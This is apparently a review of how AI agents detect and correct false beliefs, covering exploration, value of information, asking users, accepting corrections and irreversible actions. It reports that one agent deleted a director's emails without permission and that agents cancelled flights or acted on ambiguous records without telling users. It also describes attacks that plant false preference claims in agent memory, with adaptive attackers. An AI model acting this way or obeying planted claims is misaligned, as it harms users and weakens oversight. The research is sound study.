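The most direct remedy is to keep trying options that look worse. In the two-option example, suppose an agent that has given up on the new option still tries it on one turn in 20, chosen at random. It needs five more tries on average to bring its estimate back to 0.5, which takes about 100 turns. It may give up again later, but if it keeps exploring, it will eventually come to prefer the better option.

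The agent keeps losing points to this protection. If the new option really is worse by 0.1 points, trying it on one turn in 20 loses 5 points per 1,000 turns. The agent can reduce the loss by exploring less over time, but it will then take longer to correct its mistakes. If it explored with probability 1/*t* on turn *t*, it would make only about 14 exploratory tries in the first million turns.

*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports a similar trade-off in people. In a game with a learning trap, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and understood the game's structure better, but exploring can also lead to greater losses.

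More exploration doesn't always help. The instructor constantly tries both of her options and still draws the wrong conclusion. She would need to choose her comments at random, so that they no longer depend on the student's first performance. Exploration can also be dangerous, because the agent's belief may be right and testing it may cause permanent harm.

### Optimism about untried options

An agent can also start with a favourable view of anything it hasn't tried. Suppose it starts by treating the good option as if it had already succeeded four times. The option then has to fail five more times than it succeeds before the agent gives up on it. This lowers the chance of ever giving up from 67% to 13%.

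However, the optimistic agent takes longer to reject bad options. If the new option yields a reward only 40% of the time, the optimistic agent gives up after 25 trials on average instead of five, and loses 2.5 points instead of 0.5. Requiring 50 trials gives about the same protection, but the agent then loses at least 5 points on the bad option because it can't stop early.

Optimism makes an agent lose many points when there are many options to try. With 100 bad options, this agent would lose about 250 points. Optimism also gives no permanent protection, because an agent that has had enough bad luck will still abandon a good option permanently.

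### Doubt about the agent's own model

Optimism helps only with options whose value the agent is uncertain about. The tribe is certain about what would happen if it skipped the ritual, so optimism would help only if the tribe doubted its whole causal model. Halpern and colleagues propose giving an agent such doubt through two numbers: the chance that an action will produce a result the agent can't explain, and the value of discovering that result.

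In the example, the tribe gains 9 points from a day with the ritual and a sunrise, and expects 0 from a day without the ritual. Suppose it values each day at nine tenths of the day before. Performing the ritual forever is then worth 90 points. If the tribe's belief is right, skipping the ritual once and then resuming it permanently is worth 81. If the tribe thinks discovering its mistake would be worth 100 points, it should skip the ritual only if it sees at least a 47% chance of that discovery. If it values the discovery at 200 points, an 8% chance is enough.

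The tribe has no evidence for estimating either number. It would perform the ritual forever if it doubted too little and keep testing true beliefs if it doubted too much. Halpern and colleagues also note that a surprise becomes attractive only when the known options give poor results. Doubt is therefore least likely to correct a false belief the agent is comfortable with.

### Getting evidence without choosing the option

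Changing how a learner pays attention could help it avoid a trap without extra exploration. Rich and Gureckis simulated two such changes in the bee game. One gave each bee more distinctive features, and the other hid a random feature on a quarter of the turns. After 64 turns, distinctive features helped only slightly and hiding features made the learner's choices worse, but after 320 turns both changes improved its choices. Rich and Gureckis's *The limits of learning* (2018) reports that people still fell into the trap despite various interventions meant to help them.

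Feedback about options the learner didn't choose worked better. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it roughly quadrupled the odds of using the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule in the final test. Agents can sometimes get this kind of feedback from existing records. For example, the office agent could check whether the router worked on public holidays, when nobody restarted it. It would need to allow for the router's lighter load on those days, since the office was empty.

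## When to check a belief, and whether to trust the answer

An agent that doubts a belief can often check it by reading a log, running a test or asking someone. But a check takes time or money, and its result may be wrong, so the agent has to decide whether the check is worth making and how far to trust the result.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent studying the office network thinks there is a 70% chance that the router is faulty and a 30% chance that a cable is. Replacing the wrong part wastes $200. If the agent replaces the router now, its expected loss is 0.3 × $200 = $60. A perfectly reliable test would remove that loss, so the agent should pay for one only if it costs less than $60.

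The $60 is the test's value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do by deciding after seeing the answer instead of before. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decision theorists of the 1960s, including Ronald Howard. A check is worth making when its value of information exceeds its cost.

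This measure differs from expected information gain, which counts bits regardless of what the agent will do with them. If the repair firm always replaces the router and the cable together for one price, the test's expected information gain is still 0.88 bits, but the test is worth nothing because the agent would order the same job whatever the result.

Apart from the cost of a check, an agent never expects checking to leave it worse off, because it can ignore the answer. But it estimates the value of a check from its current beliefs. An agent that was wrongly 99% sure about the router would value the test at only $2 and probably skip it. An agent that was completely certain, like the tribe with its dawn ritual, would value a test at nothing.

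### Asking a source that may be wrong

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) derives a rule for deciding when to consult a fallible source. The agent in the paper remembers a user's preferences for weeks. Suppose it remembers that the user likes detailed explanations, then reads a sentence saying the user now wants short summaries. The user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document. The agent can accept the change, reject it or ask the user.

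To compare these options, measure every cost in units of one mistake. Suppose the agent would be wrong 30% of the time if it decided alone. Asking costs 0.05, which means the agent would accept an extra five-percentage-point risk of a mistake to avoid having to ask. The answer is wrong 10% of the time. If the agent asks and follows the answer, its expected loss is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, half of what it would lose by deciding alone. Asking therefore pays when

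cost of asking + error rate of the answer < error rate of deciding alone

Applying the rule case by case is better than setting a general policy. Suppose the agent's 30% error rate is an average of easy cases, where it is wrong 10% of the time, and equally common hard cases, where it can only guess. Asking every time has an expected loss of 0.15. Asking only in the hard cases lowers this to (0.10 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.125.

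The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that the source is equally likely to be wrong whether the claim is true or false. It also assumes that whatever misled the agent has not misled the source. The agent also has to know the source's error rate. If the answers were actually wrong 30% of the time, asking would have an expected loss of 0.35, and the agent would have done better without asking. Hossain and colleagues point out that their theorem takes the accuracy of the answers as given, so it does not show that real answers are accurate.

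An agent can also weigh an answer against its earlier evidence instead of following it outright. Hossain and colleagues say this can reduce errors further, but under their assumptions it can't do so for a single yes-or-no answer. If the answer is more reliable than the agent's own evidence, an agent using Bayes' rule will follow the answer anyway. If the answer is less reliable, the agent will keep its original decision, so it had no reason to ask.

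An agent's earlier evidence becomes useful when it gets more than one answer. Suppose its own evidence is right 70% of the time, and it consults two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. Both sources are wrong in 4% of cases. In another 32% they disagree and cancel out, so the agent relies on its own evidence, which is wrong in 30% of those cases. Its overall error rate is 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 13.6%. If it had ignored its own evidence and tossed a coin whenever the sources disagreed, the rate would have been 20%, the same as with one source.

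### Choosing which belief to check

An agent on a long task may hold dozens of beliefs and have time to check only a few. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose a method called EnvProbe for choosing among them. The agent keeps a list of separate beliefs, such as where an object is or whether a tool is available. These beliefs go out of date because the world changes while the agent works. Before each action, EnvProbe gives every belief a score by adding up four numbers between 0 and 1:

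- **Importance:** how much the belief matters to the task, relative to the most important belief.
- **Dependence:** how directly the next planned action relies on the belief.
- **Age:** the estimated number of steps since the agent last checked the belief, divided by ten and capped at 1.
- **Uncertainty:** 1 minus the agent's stated confidence in the belief.

The agent then considers the belief with the highest score. If the score reaches a set threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget, it looks up the true value, replaces the old belief and makes a new plan. Otherwise it carries out its planned action. Each check takes one step that the agent could have used for the task.

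Suppose the agent is about to use a tool that is essential to its task. It is 90% confident that the tool is available, and it last checked five steps ago. This belief scores 1 for importance, 1 for dependence, 0.5 for age and 0.1 for uncertainty, a total of 2.6. A belief about an unimportant object might score 0.2, 0, 1 and 0.6 on the same measures, a total of 1.8. The agent would check the tool first, although it is much less sure about the object.

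Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with the small model GPT-4o mini in three simulated worlds. One involved tools that depended on each other, and the other two involved locations and routes. Accuracy is the share of the agent's beliefs that were true at the end of a run. The published figures compare two policies at a time:

| Tasks | Policy | Accuracy | Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
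| Tools | EnvProbe | 43.1% | Checks on a fixed schedule | 31.3% |
| Spatial | EnvProbe | 34.1% | Checks on a fixed schedule | 30.3% |
| Spatial | EnvProbe, with a second model reviewing each choice | 34.1% | EnvProbe | 33.9% |
| Spatial | Checks guided by stated uncertainty alone | 30.3% | Checks on a fixed schedule | 30.7% |
| Spatial | No checks | 38.7% | Checks guided by stated uncertainty alone | 35.2% |

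The policy guided by stated uncertainty has two different scores, so the rows probably cover different sets of runs, and only comparisons within a row are safe. EnvProbe did better than a fixed schedule, especially on the tool tasks. None of these comparisons directly tests Song and Cai's conclusion that EnvProbe also does much better than making no checks. Only one row includes an agent that never checked anything, and that agent did better.

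The agent's stated uncertainty was a poor guide to which beliefs were false. On the tool tasks, leaving it out of the score raised accuracy from 43.1% to 48.8%, and using only importance and dependence raised it to 49.1%. Leaving out importance lowered accuracy to 27.1%, and leaving out dependence lowered it to 31.0%. Uncertainty was a poor guide partly because an agent that checks only the beliefs it doubts can't discover the false ones it holds confidently. If it is confident in 60% of its false beliefs, such checks can find at most the other 40%.

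However, leaving out uncertainty cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai see this as a trade-off between correcting beliefs and making progress on the task. Suppose a task needs ten useful actions, the agent has 20 steps, and each action has a 60% chance of being useful. With no checks, the agent succeeds 87% of the time. If it spends eight steps on checks that don't improve its actions, it succeeds only 8% of the time.

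EnvProbe achieved its largest gain on the tool tasks, but by Song and Cai's count, none of its checks there corrected a false belief. The count is probably faulty, since a policy that was told which beliefs were false also scored zero, and Song and Cai blame limitations in the scoring. It is still unclear how the checks improved accuracy. On the spatial tasks, where the count seems to work, 73.5% of EnvProbe's checks corrected a false belief, compared with 55.0% of randomly chosen checks.

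Every check in these worlds returned the truth, so the agent could safely replace its old belief with the result. In real environments, a check can return a false reading, and an agent that overwrites a true belief with a false one keeps no record of what it believed before.

### Comparing beliefs between agents

*ExComm* (2026) describes a more cautious way to handle corrections. Several copies of an agent, usually four, work on the same problem in parallel. After each step:

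1. A separate checker reads the agents' beliefs and lists claims that contradict each other.
2. The checker uses tools, such as web search or a program it writes, to work out which claim is right.
3. It sends its finding only to the agents involved in the contradiction.
4. Those agents add the finding to their notes as a suggestion that may be wrong, and keep the original belief beside it.
5. Another module compares the agents' plans and redirects any that are too similar.

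A contradiction shows where to look even if every agent is confident. To see how often this would help, the researchers sorted the errors that four Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite agents made on competition mathematics and on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research:

| What the other agents believed at that step | Mathematics | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Something that contradicted the error | 71.5% | 67.0% |
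| Nothing relevant | 22.9% | 19.4% |
| The same error | 5.6% | 13.6% |

Language models did the sorting, so the percentages are approximate. They are also an upper limit on what comparing beliefs can expose, because the checker may overlook a contradiction or resolve it wrongly.

With this method, the agents' majority answer was right 46.2% of the time on average across five sets of problems. Four agents working independently scored 39.8%, and the best alternative, which searched among partial solutions and kept the most promising, scored 40.5%. With Qwen3.5-4B, the method scored 62.3% and the best alternative 57.3%. The Gemini agents also corrected 38.7% of their errors before giving a final answer, about twice the share in any other method.

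Adding the parts of the method one at a time shows where the improvement came from:

| Version | Accuracy, mathematics (AIME 2024) | Accuracy, hardest GAIA tasks | Errors corrected, mathematics | Errors corrected, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 65.3% | 9.0% | 32.6% | 9.7% |
| Checker added, findings overwrite beliefs | 68.3% | 8.0% | 33.5% | 12.0% |
| Findings kept beside the old beliefs | 71.4% | 9.3% | 33.6% | 13.3% |
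| Similar plans redirected | 72.5% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 25.6% |

Keeping the old beliefs helped a little on both tests, though the smaller differences may be due to chance. The share of errors corrected rose sharply only when the agents also had to follow different plans. A plausible reason is that agents that take the same route tend to make the same mistakes, so they disagree less.

Sharing too much can undo this benefit. When another method merged all the agents' work after each step, their reasoning became almost identical, and accuracy averaged 42.6%. Sending each agent only the finding it needs, as *ExComm* proposes, kept the agents' reasoning much more varied.

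### Asking the user

An agent usually can't find out what a person wants by inspecting the environment. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents ask for this information. It used 74 website tasks, such as booking a trip or comparing products, and had a language model play users of different ages and backgrounds. Each simulated user knew the full task but described it in their own words, often leaving things out. The agent could ask up to five questions.

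Nine models met 68.9% of the tasks' requirements on average when they received the original instructions, and 44.1% when they received a user's version of them. They seldom asked for what was missing. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and the other seven in less than 5%. On tasks that involved taking an action, such as sending an email, GPT-6 Astra asked in 54% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49%.

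Many of the questions were poorly chosen. Of 609 questions, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement.

About 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. An agent that received the original instruction asked no questions and succeeded. Checking the users' answers against the dates on the website might have exposed the mistake.

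Agents asked more often on harder tasks, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.29 doesn't prove that wrong answers caused the failures. Li and colleagues therefore tested GPT-6 Astra by requiring it to ask at least one question before it acted. This didn't help with the users' versions of the tasks, where the average score fell from 43.4% to 42.1%.

On action tasks with the original instructions, which were already complete, the compulsory question lowered the score from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five runs changed from success to failure and one from failure to success, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the five new failures, the simulated user's answer added a condition that wasn't in the instruction, and the agent followed it. Asking a question can't help an agent that already has all the information it needs, and a wrong answer can make it fail.

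The 9% figure comes from simulated users, so it doesn't estimate how often real people are wrong. Li and colleagues told the simulated users to give a plausible answer whenever the task didn't settle a question, and 78% of the answers contained details that were not in the task. A real customer who adds a condition usually means it, but in this test an agent that followed such a condition could fail because the researchers had fixed the goal beforehand.

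### Asking only when the answer matters

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a program that estimates the value of a question before asking it. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and suggests possible questions. For each question, the program simulates the user's answer under the different meanings and estimates how good the agent's response would be afterwards. It then subtracts an amount for the user's effort in reading and answering. The agent asks only if the resulting value is higher than the expected value of acting straight away.

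One test used cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, nearly the same share as an agent that always asked, and it asked one eleventh as many questions. When REVOIR also saw examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

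A second test used ambiguous questions, where the agent had to work out what the user meant. Two methods that tried to reduce uncertainty whether or not it affected the answer were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Longer reasoning did not replace the need to estimate a question's value. When GPT-5.4-mini had to decide for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at reasoning-effort settings above low.

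Asking first is also less valuable when the user can easily correct a wrong response, because acting then gives the agent information too. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accounted for this in the calculation and let users correct the answers. In a test with a small Llama model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more.

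These estimates depend on how the program expects the user to reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried an inattentive simulated user, and describe REVOIR as reasonably robust when its model of the user is wrong. They have not yet tested it with real users. The program also looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with another.

### When to accept a correction

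People also correct agents without being asked, and they may be wrong. If someone tells a household robot that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2, the robot can waste time by accepting a false correction or by rejecting a true one. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, compare these risks. If π is the probability that the correction is true, then

expected loss from accepting = (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false correction

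expected loss from rejecting = π × cost of rejecting a true correction

The agent has four possible responses, including inspecting the place and asking the speaker to clarify. The GAVA program chooses the one with the lowest expected loss, which includes a penalty for inspecting or asking.

In the saltshaker example from the household simulation ALFWorld, the agent considers the correction equally likely to be true or false. Wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting it is a loss of 1, so either choice has an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a penalty of 0.25 and looking has a penalty of 0.10, so the agent goes to look. It finds the cabinet closed and still can't tell whether the saltshaker is inside. It opens the door and sees only a bottle and a plate. Since the simulation always lists everything in an open cabinet, the agent can now reject the correction. If it had asked the same person again,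 they might have just repeated a persistent error.

The better choice can change when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that a correction is true, but accepting a false correction has a loss of 10, while rejecting a true one has a loss of 1. Accepting then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the agent can't check, it should reject the correction even though it is probably true. If it can check at a loss of 0.10, it can avoid both risks.

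Cheng and colleagues tested the program on 972 corrections, half of them true. It judged all of them correctly, and so did an agent that always looked, because looking in this simulation always reveals the truth. The more useful question is whether an agent can avoid some of the checks. Cheng and colleagues gave GAVA a count of where objects had been in earlier training games and estimated the probability that a correction was true as

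(times in the claimed place + 1) ÷ (times in the claimed place or the alternative + 2)

If a kind of object had been in the claimed place 18 times and never in the alternative, the estimate would be 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. Accepting the correction would have an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 penalty for looking, so the agent would accept it without checking. Skipping the check saves effort, but the agent sometimes accepts a false correction because it sounds plausible or rejects a true one because it sounds odd.

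In a follow-up test on 308 corrections, using the counts instead of starting from 50% lowered the average combined penalty for actions, questions and mistakes by 0.52. The agent misjudged four corrections. Much of the reduction may have come from the counts themselves, because GAVA did not reliably beat a simpler policy that used the same counts and could ask the speaker but didn't weigh the value of looking. The speakers were all simulated, and the agent received each correction as a clearly stated claim, so the test didn't cover the risk of misunderstanding the speaker.

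### When the agent cannot look for itself

There is no cabinet to open when the correction concerns a person's preferences. The agent of Hossain and colleagues has to judge from the message, the history and, if necessary, the user's reply. They compared it with two simpler rules on conversations that language models had written. Some contained a genuine change of preference, and others contained a false claim planted by an attacker:

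| Rule | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine changes the agent followed |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statement | 51.6% | 85.7% |
| Accept changes only through the user's own channel | 20.0% | 74.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% |

The simpler rules illustrate a general limit. Suppose genuine and planted messages look exactly alike to a rule. If it accepts 80% of the genuine ones, it also accepts 80% of the planted ones, so its two error rates are 20% and 80%. Whatever share it accepts, the two rates add up to 100%. If the messages differ somewhat, then

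share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − *D*

Here *D* is the largest gap that any rule using the same information could achieve between the share of genuine messages it accepts and the share of planted messages it accepts. Hossain and colleagues estimated *D* at 0.34 for rules that use only the channel a message came through and the time since the agent last confirmed its old belief. Any such rule's two error rates must therefore add up to at least 66%. On the matched messages used for this estimate, the rule that trusted only the user's channel accepted 21% of the planted claims and rejected 46% of the genuine changes, a total of 67%, which is close to the minimum.

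A better rule for when to check a belief needs more information. CAPTURE uses the whole conversation history and asks the user when its uncertainty about what to do is too high. It asked in about 8% of turns. When it could not ask, the share of genuine changes it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points.

The history is especially useful when the channel is misleading. In some attacks, the user unknowingly pasted a passage containing the attacker's claim into the conversation. These attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against the rule that trusted the user's channel and 17.5% against CAPTURE.

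But an attacker who knows how CAPTURE works can write claims that look more like genuine changes. When Hossain and colleagues simulated such an attacker, its success rate against CAPTURE rose from 11.5% to 24.7%. The rate against the channel rule was 22.1%, too close to tell which was safer, but CAPTURE still followed more of the genuine changes. Both results assume that the attacker can't tamper with the user's reply when the agent asks.

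## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Acting is often as good a check as asking. If the agent studying the office network replaces a cable and the fault remains, it has learned that the cable probably wasn't the cause, and it can put the old one back. But if it deletes the only backup to find out whether anyone needs it, it can't restore the backup when someone does.

Learning by trial and error assumes that the agent can recover from any trial. Suppose an agent keeps trying a doubtful option on one turn in 20, to avoid getting stuck with a false belief about it, and each try has a 1% chance of doing permanent harm. The agent has a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 turns without permanent harm, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 10,000.

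Most mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Either the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other, or the agent is returned to the start after each attempt. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why some assumption is necessary. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which before it chooses, and it cannot switch afterwards.

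### Why a guarantee of optimality is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result. It concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that their expected future reward eventually approaches the best they could get from their current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets this standard once it does the best a trapped agent can. The argument runs as follows:

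1. The agent is certain to become optimal in every computable environment, which is any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
2. The true environment contains no "heaven", where the agent would receive nearly the maximum reward forever.
3. Suppose the agent tries some plan ten times in a recurring situation and then never again. Another computable environment matches the true one until the eleventh try, then pays the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments, and in the second one it would miss that reward forever. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must keep trying every plan in every recurring situation.
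4. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, one of those plans will eventually do so, because each such try carries at least some fixed chance of destruction.

Therefore, with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or its opportunities for destruction run out. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no such opportunities left "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the means to destroy itself only by losing much of its ability to act, since even a pen gives a person such means. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had those means. An agent might also run out of opportunities because people made its surroundings safer. So the theorem doesn't prove that every such agent comes to harm, and it doesn't give a time by which either outcome must happen.

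A second version of the theorem covers agents whose shortfall has to vanish only on average. These agents are destroyed unless the share of time in which they could be destroyed shrinks toward zero.

Neither version covers an agent that simply maximises expected reward given its beliefs, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. Such an agent may stop exploring. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is about 1 in 103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward.

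This agent will miss out on the payments if they start at step 1,000, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to be destroyed. The theorem doesn't show that the agent is safe either, because a false belief could still lead it to a fatal action.

### Planning for the worst

An agent can avoid dangerous trials by letting someone more experienced choose for it. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combines this with pessimism. It assigns a probability to each of many models of the world, then selects models from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds a threshold, such as 95%. It picks the plan whose worst result among the selected models is best.

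Suppose the office agent is considering an update to the router. It gives 80% probability to a model in which the update is harmless, 12% to one in which it causes a short outage and 8% to one in which it ruins the router. On a scale from 0 to 1, updating is worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0 in these models, and leaving the router alone is worth 0.5 in all three. At 90% pessimism, the agent considers only the first two models, because their combined probability is 92%. The worst value of updating is then 0.6, so it installs the update. At 95% it also has to consider the third model, where updating is worth 0, so it leaves the router alone.

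A pessimistic agent would learn little without help, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. It randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor according to its beliefs, then uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. If that value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

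Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while its chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never be the first to make that event happen. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. However, the agent's list must include the true model of the world, and the calculations are generally too large for any real computer.

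### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids these calculations by having the agent judge how familiar a situation is. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the agent's chance of getting through the whole task. The agent never observes these chances. It aims to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

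In general, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot be sure of avoiding catastrophe. If situations fall into many groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help in the others, the agent has to guess in most of them. In the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

Two further assumptions make the goal achievable. The mentor's behaviour must follow some rule from a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. What the agent learns in one situation must also carry over to similar ones:

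extra risk from copying the mentor's action in a similar situation ≤ *L* × distance between the situations

Here *L* is a fixed number. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the distance measure must place the two X-rays far apart.

A standard learning program proposes each action. The agent takes the action if the mentor has done so in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The learning program limits the number of mistakes, and asking limits the damage from each one. If *L* is 0.1 and the agent acts alone only within a distance of 0.01 from a situation where the mentor took the same action, each mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, so 20 mistakes add at most 2 percentage points.

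As the task gets longer, the total extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero. The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, *T*, but only slightly if it takes many features to describe a situation. With *n* features, the questions grow roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues lower this to (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), in return for a slightly slower fall in risk. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, a million steps would require:

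| Features | Questions, 2024 algorithm | Questions, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 370,000 | 180,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

With ten features, the factor that drives the extra risk to zero has fallen only to about one half by then, so the guarantee has little practical use. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is barely slower than *T* when *n* is large, and suggest giving the agent data before it starts.

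The later paper also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent starts in the same state as the mentor and is never reset, and its average reward per step approaches the mentor's. If the agent gets permanently stuck in a bad state when the mentor would have reached a good one, that counts as a failure for the rest of the task.

### When the mentor errs or the agent misses the danger

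All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. A mentor with a 0.01% chance of disaster per step gets through 10,000 steps without one only 37% of the time, and an agent that matches this mentor does no better. Plaut and colleagues advise against using an agent in a high-stakes job without a mentor who is almost always safe. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule, which excludes a mentor who sometimes slips at random.

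Cohen and Hutter allow for a mentor who acts partly at random, but their safety result doesn't rule out the mentor causing a disaster. Once the mentor has deleted a customer's records, for instance, the result no longer guarantees that the agent won't do the same. They also warn that a mentor who would never take a dangerous series of actions may still fail to recognise it as dangerous. Approving an agent's plan is therefore harder than showing the agent what to do.

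If the agent in Plaut and colleagues' work mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it doesn't ask, and nothing limits the damage from a wrong action. Their proof assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built such a detector. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these detectors can't guarantee safety, because a detector that fails to raise an alarm allows a dangerous action, and operators learn from false alarms to ignore the warnings.

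The pessimistic agent doesn't need a detector, but its worst case may also leave out the real danger if the true model is missing from its list or too improbable for the agent to consider.

When no mentor is available, an agent can choose to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proves a guarantee for this approach, provided the agent starts with a policy that already works in familiar situations. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows.

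### Making actions reversible

Designers can also reduce the number of actions that need such caution. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, about half of which were in software engineering. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would still have a 55% chance of including at least one that was.

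In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the cases where it was clear whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to report serious damage, so this isn't the rate for all mistakes.

A sandbox limits how far damage spreads by restricting the files a program can reach. But an agent can still delete the files it can reach, and a strict sandbox blocks legitimate work, which leads users to turn it off. Blocking particular commands is also unreliable because an agent can delete a file in many ways.

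Zhong and colleagues built a file system that saves earlier versions and holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

Being able to undo changes doesn't help if the agent doesn't notice anything wrong. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested the same file system in 102 dangerous runs without anyone approving commands. Three of the 66 runs in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. A file system also can't take back a sent email or a leaked password. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to undo an agent's changes, and even fewer covered effects outside the agent.

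People usually rely on confirmation for actions that cannot be undone. But Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, but this helps only if they step in before it does something irreversible. An agent can also lose an instruction to wait for approval. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts how an agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails without permission. The director believed that the agent had lost the instruction when it summarised their conversation. Software that blocks deletions until the user approves them works even if the agent loses the instruction.

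### Do agents ask before a lasting change?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and decline or question the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information, so the prospect of a lasting change didn't make them more careful. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

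Newer models do better when they can see a reason for doubt. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents irreversible tasks such as cancelling a flight reservation for "Sophia Silva". In some versions, two reservations matched the name, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. They compared 36 earlier agents with Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models:

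| What the search showed | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The second row mainly reflects a fault in the search tool. If the agent can't tell from what it reads whether there was one match or two, it can't be more careful only when there are two. Among the earlier agents that saw a count, the rate fell from 54% to 9% when they were told to do only what the user's words authorised, but this instruction also made them hold back when there was only one record.

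In a test with 13 earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often once they could undo the change. Twelve agents acted after seeing a count of two, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

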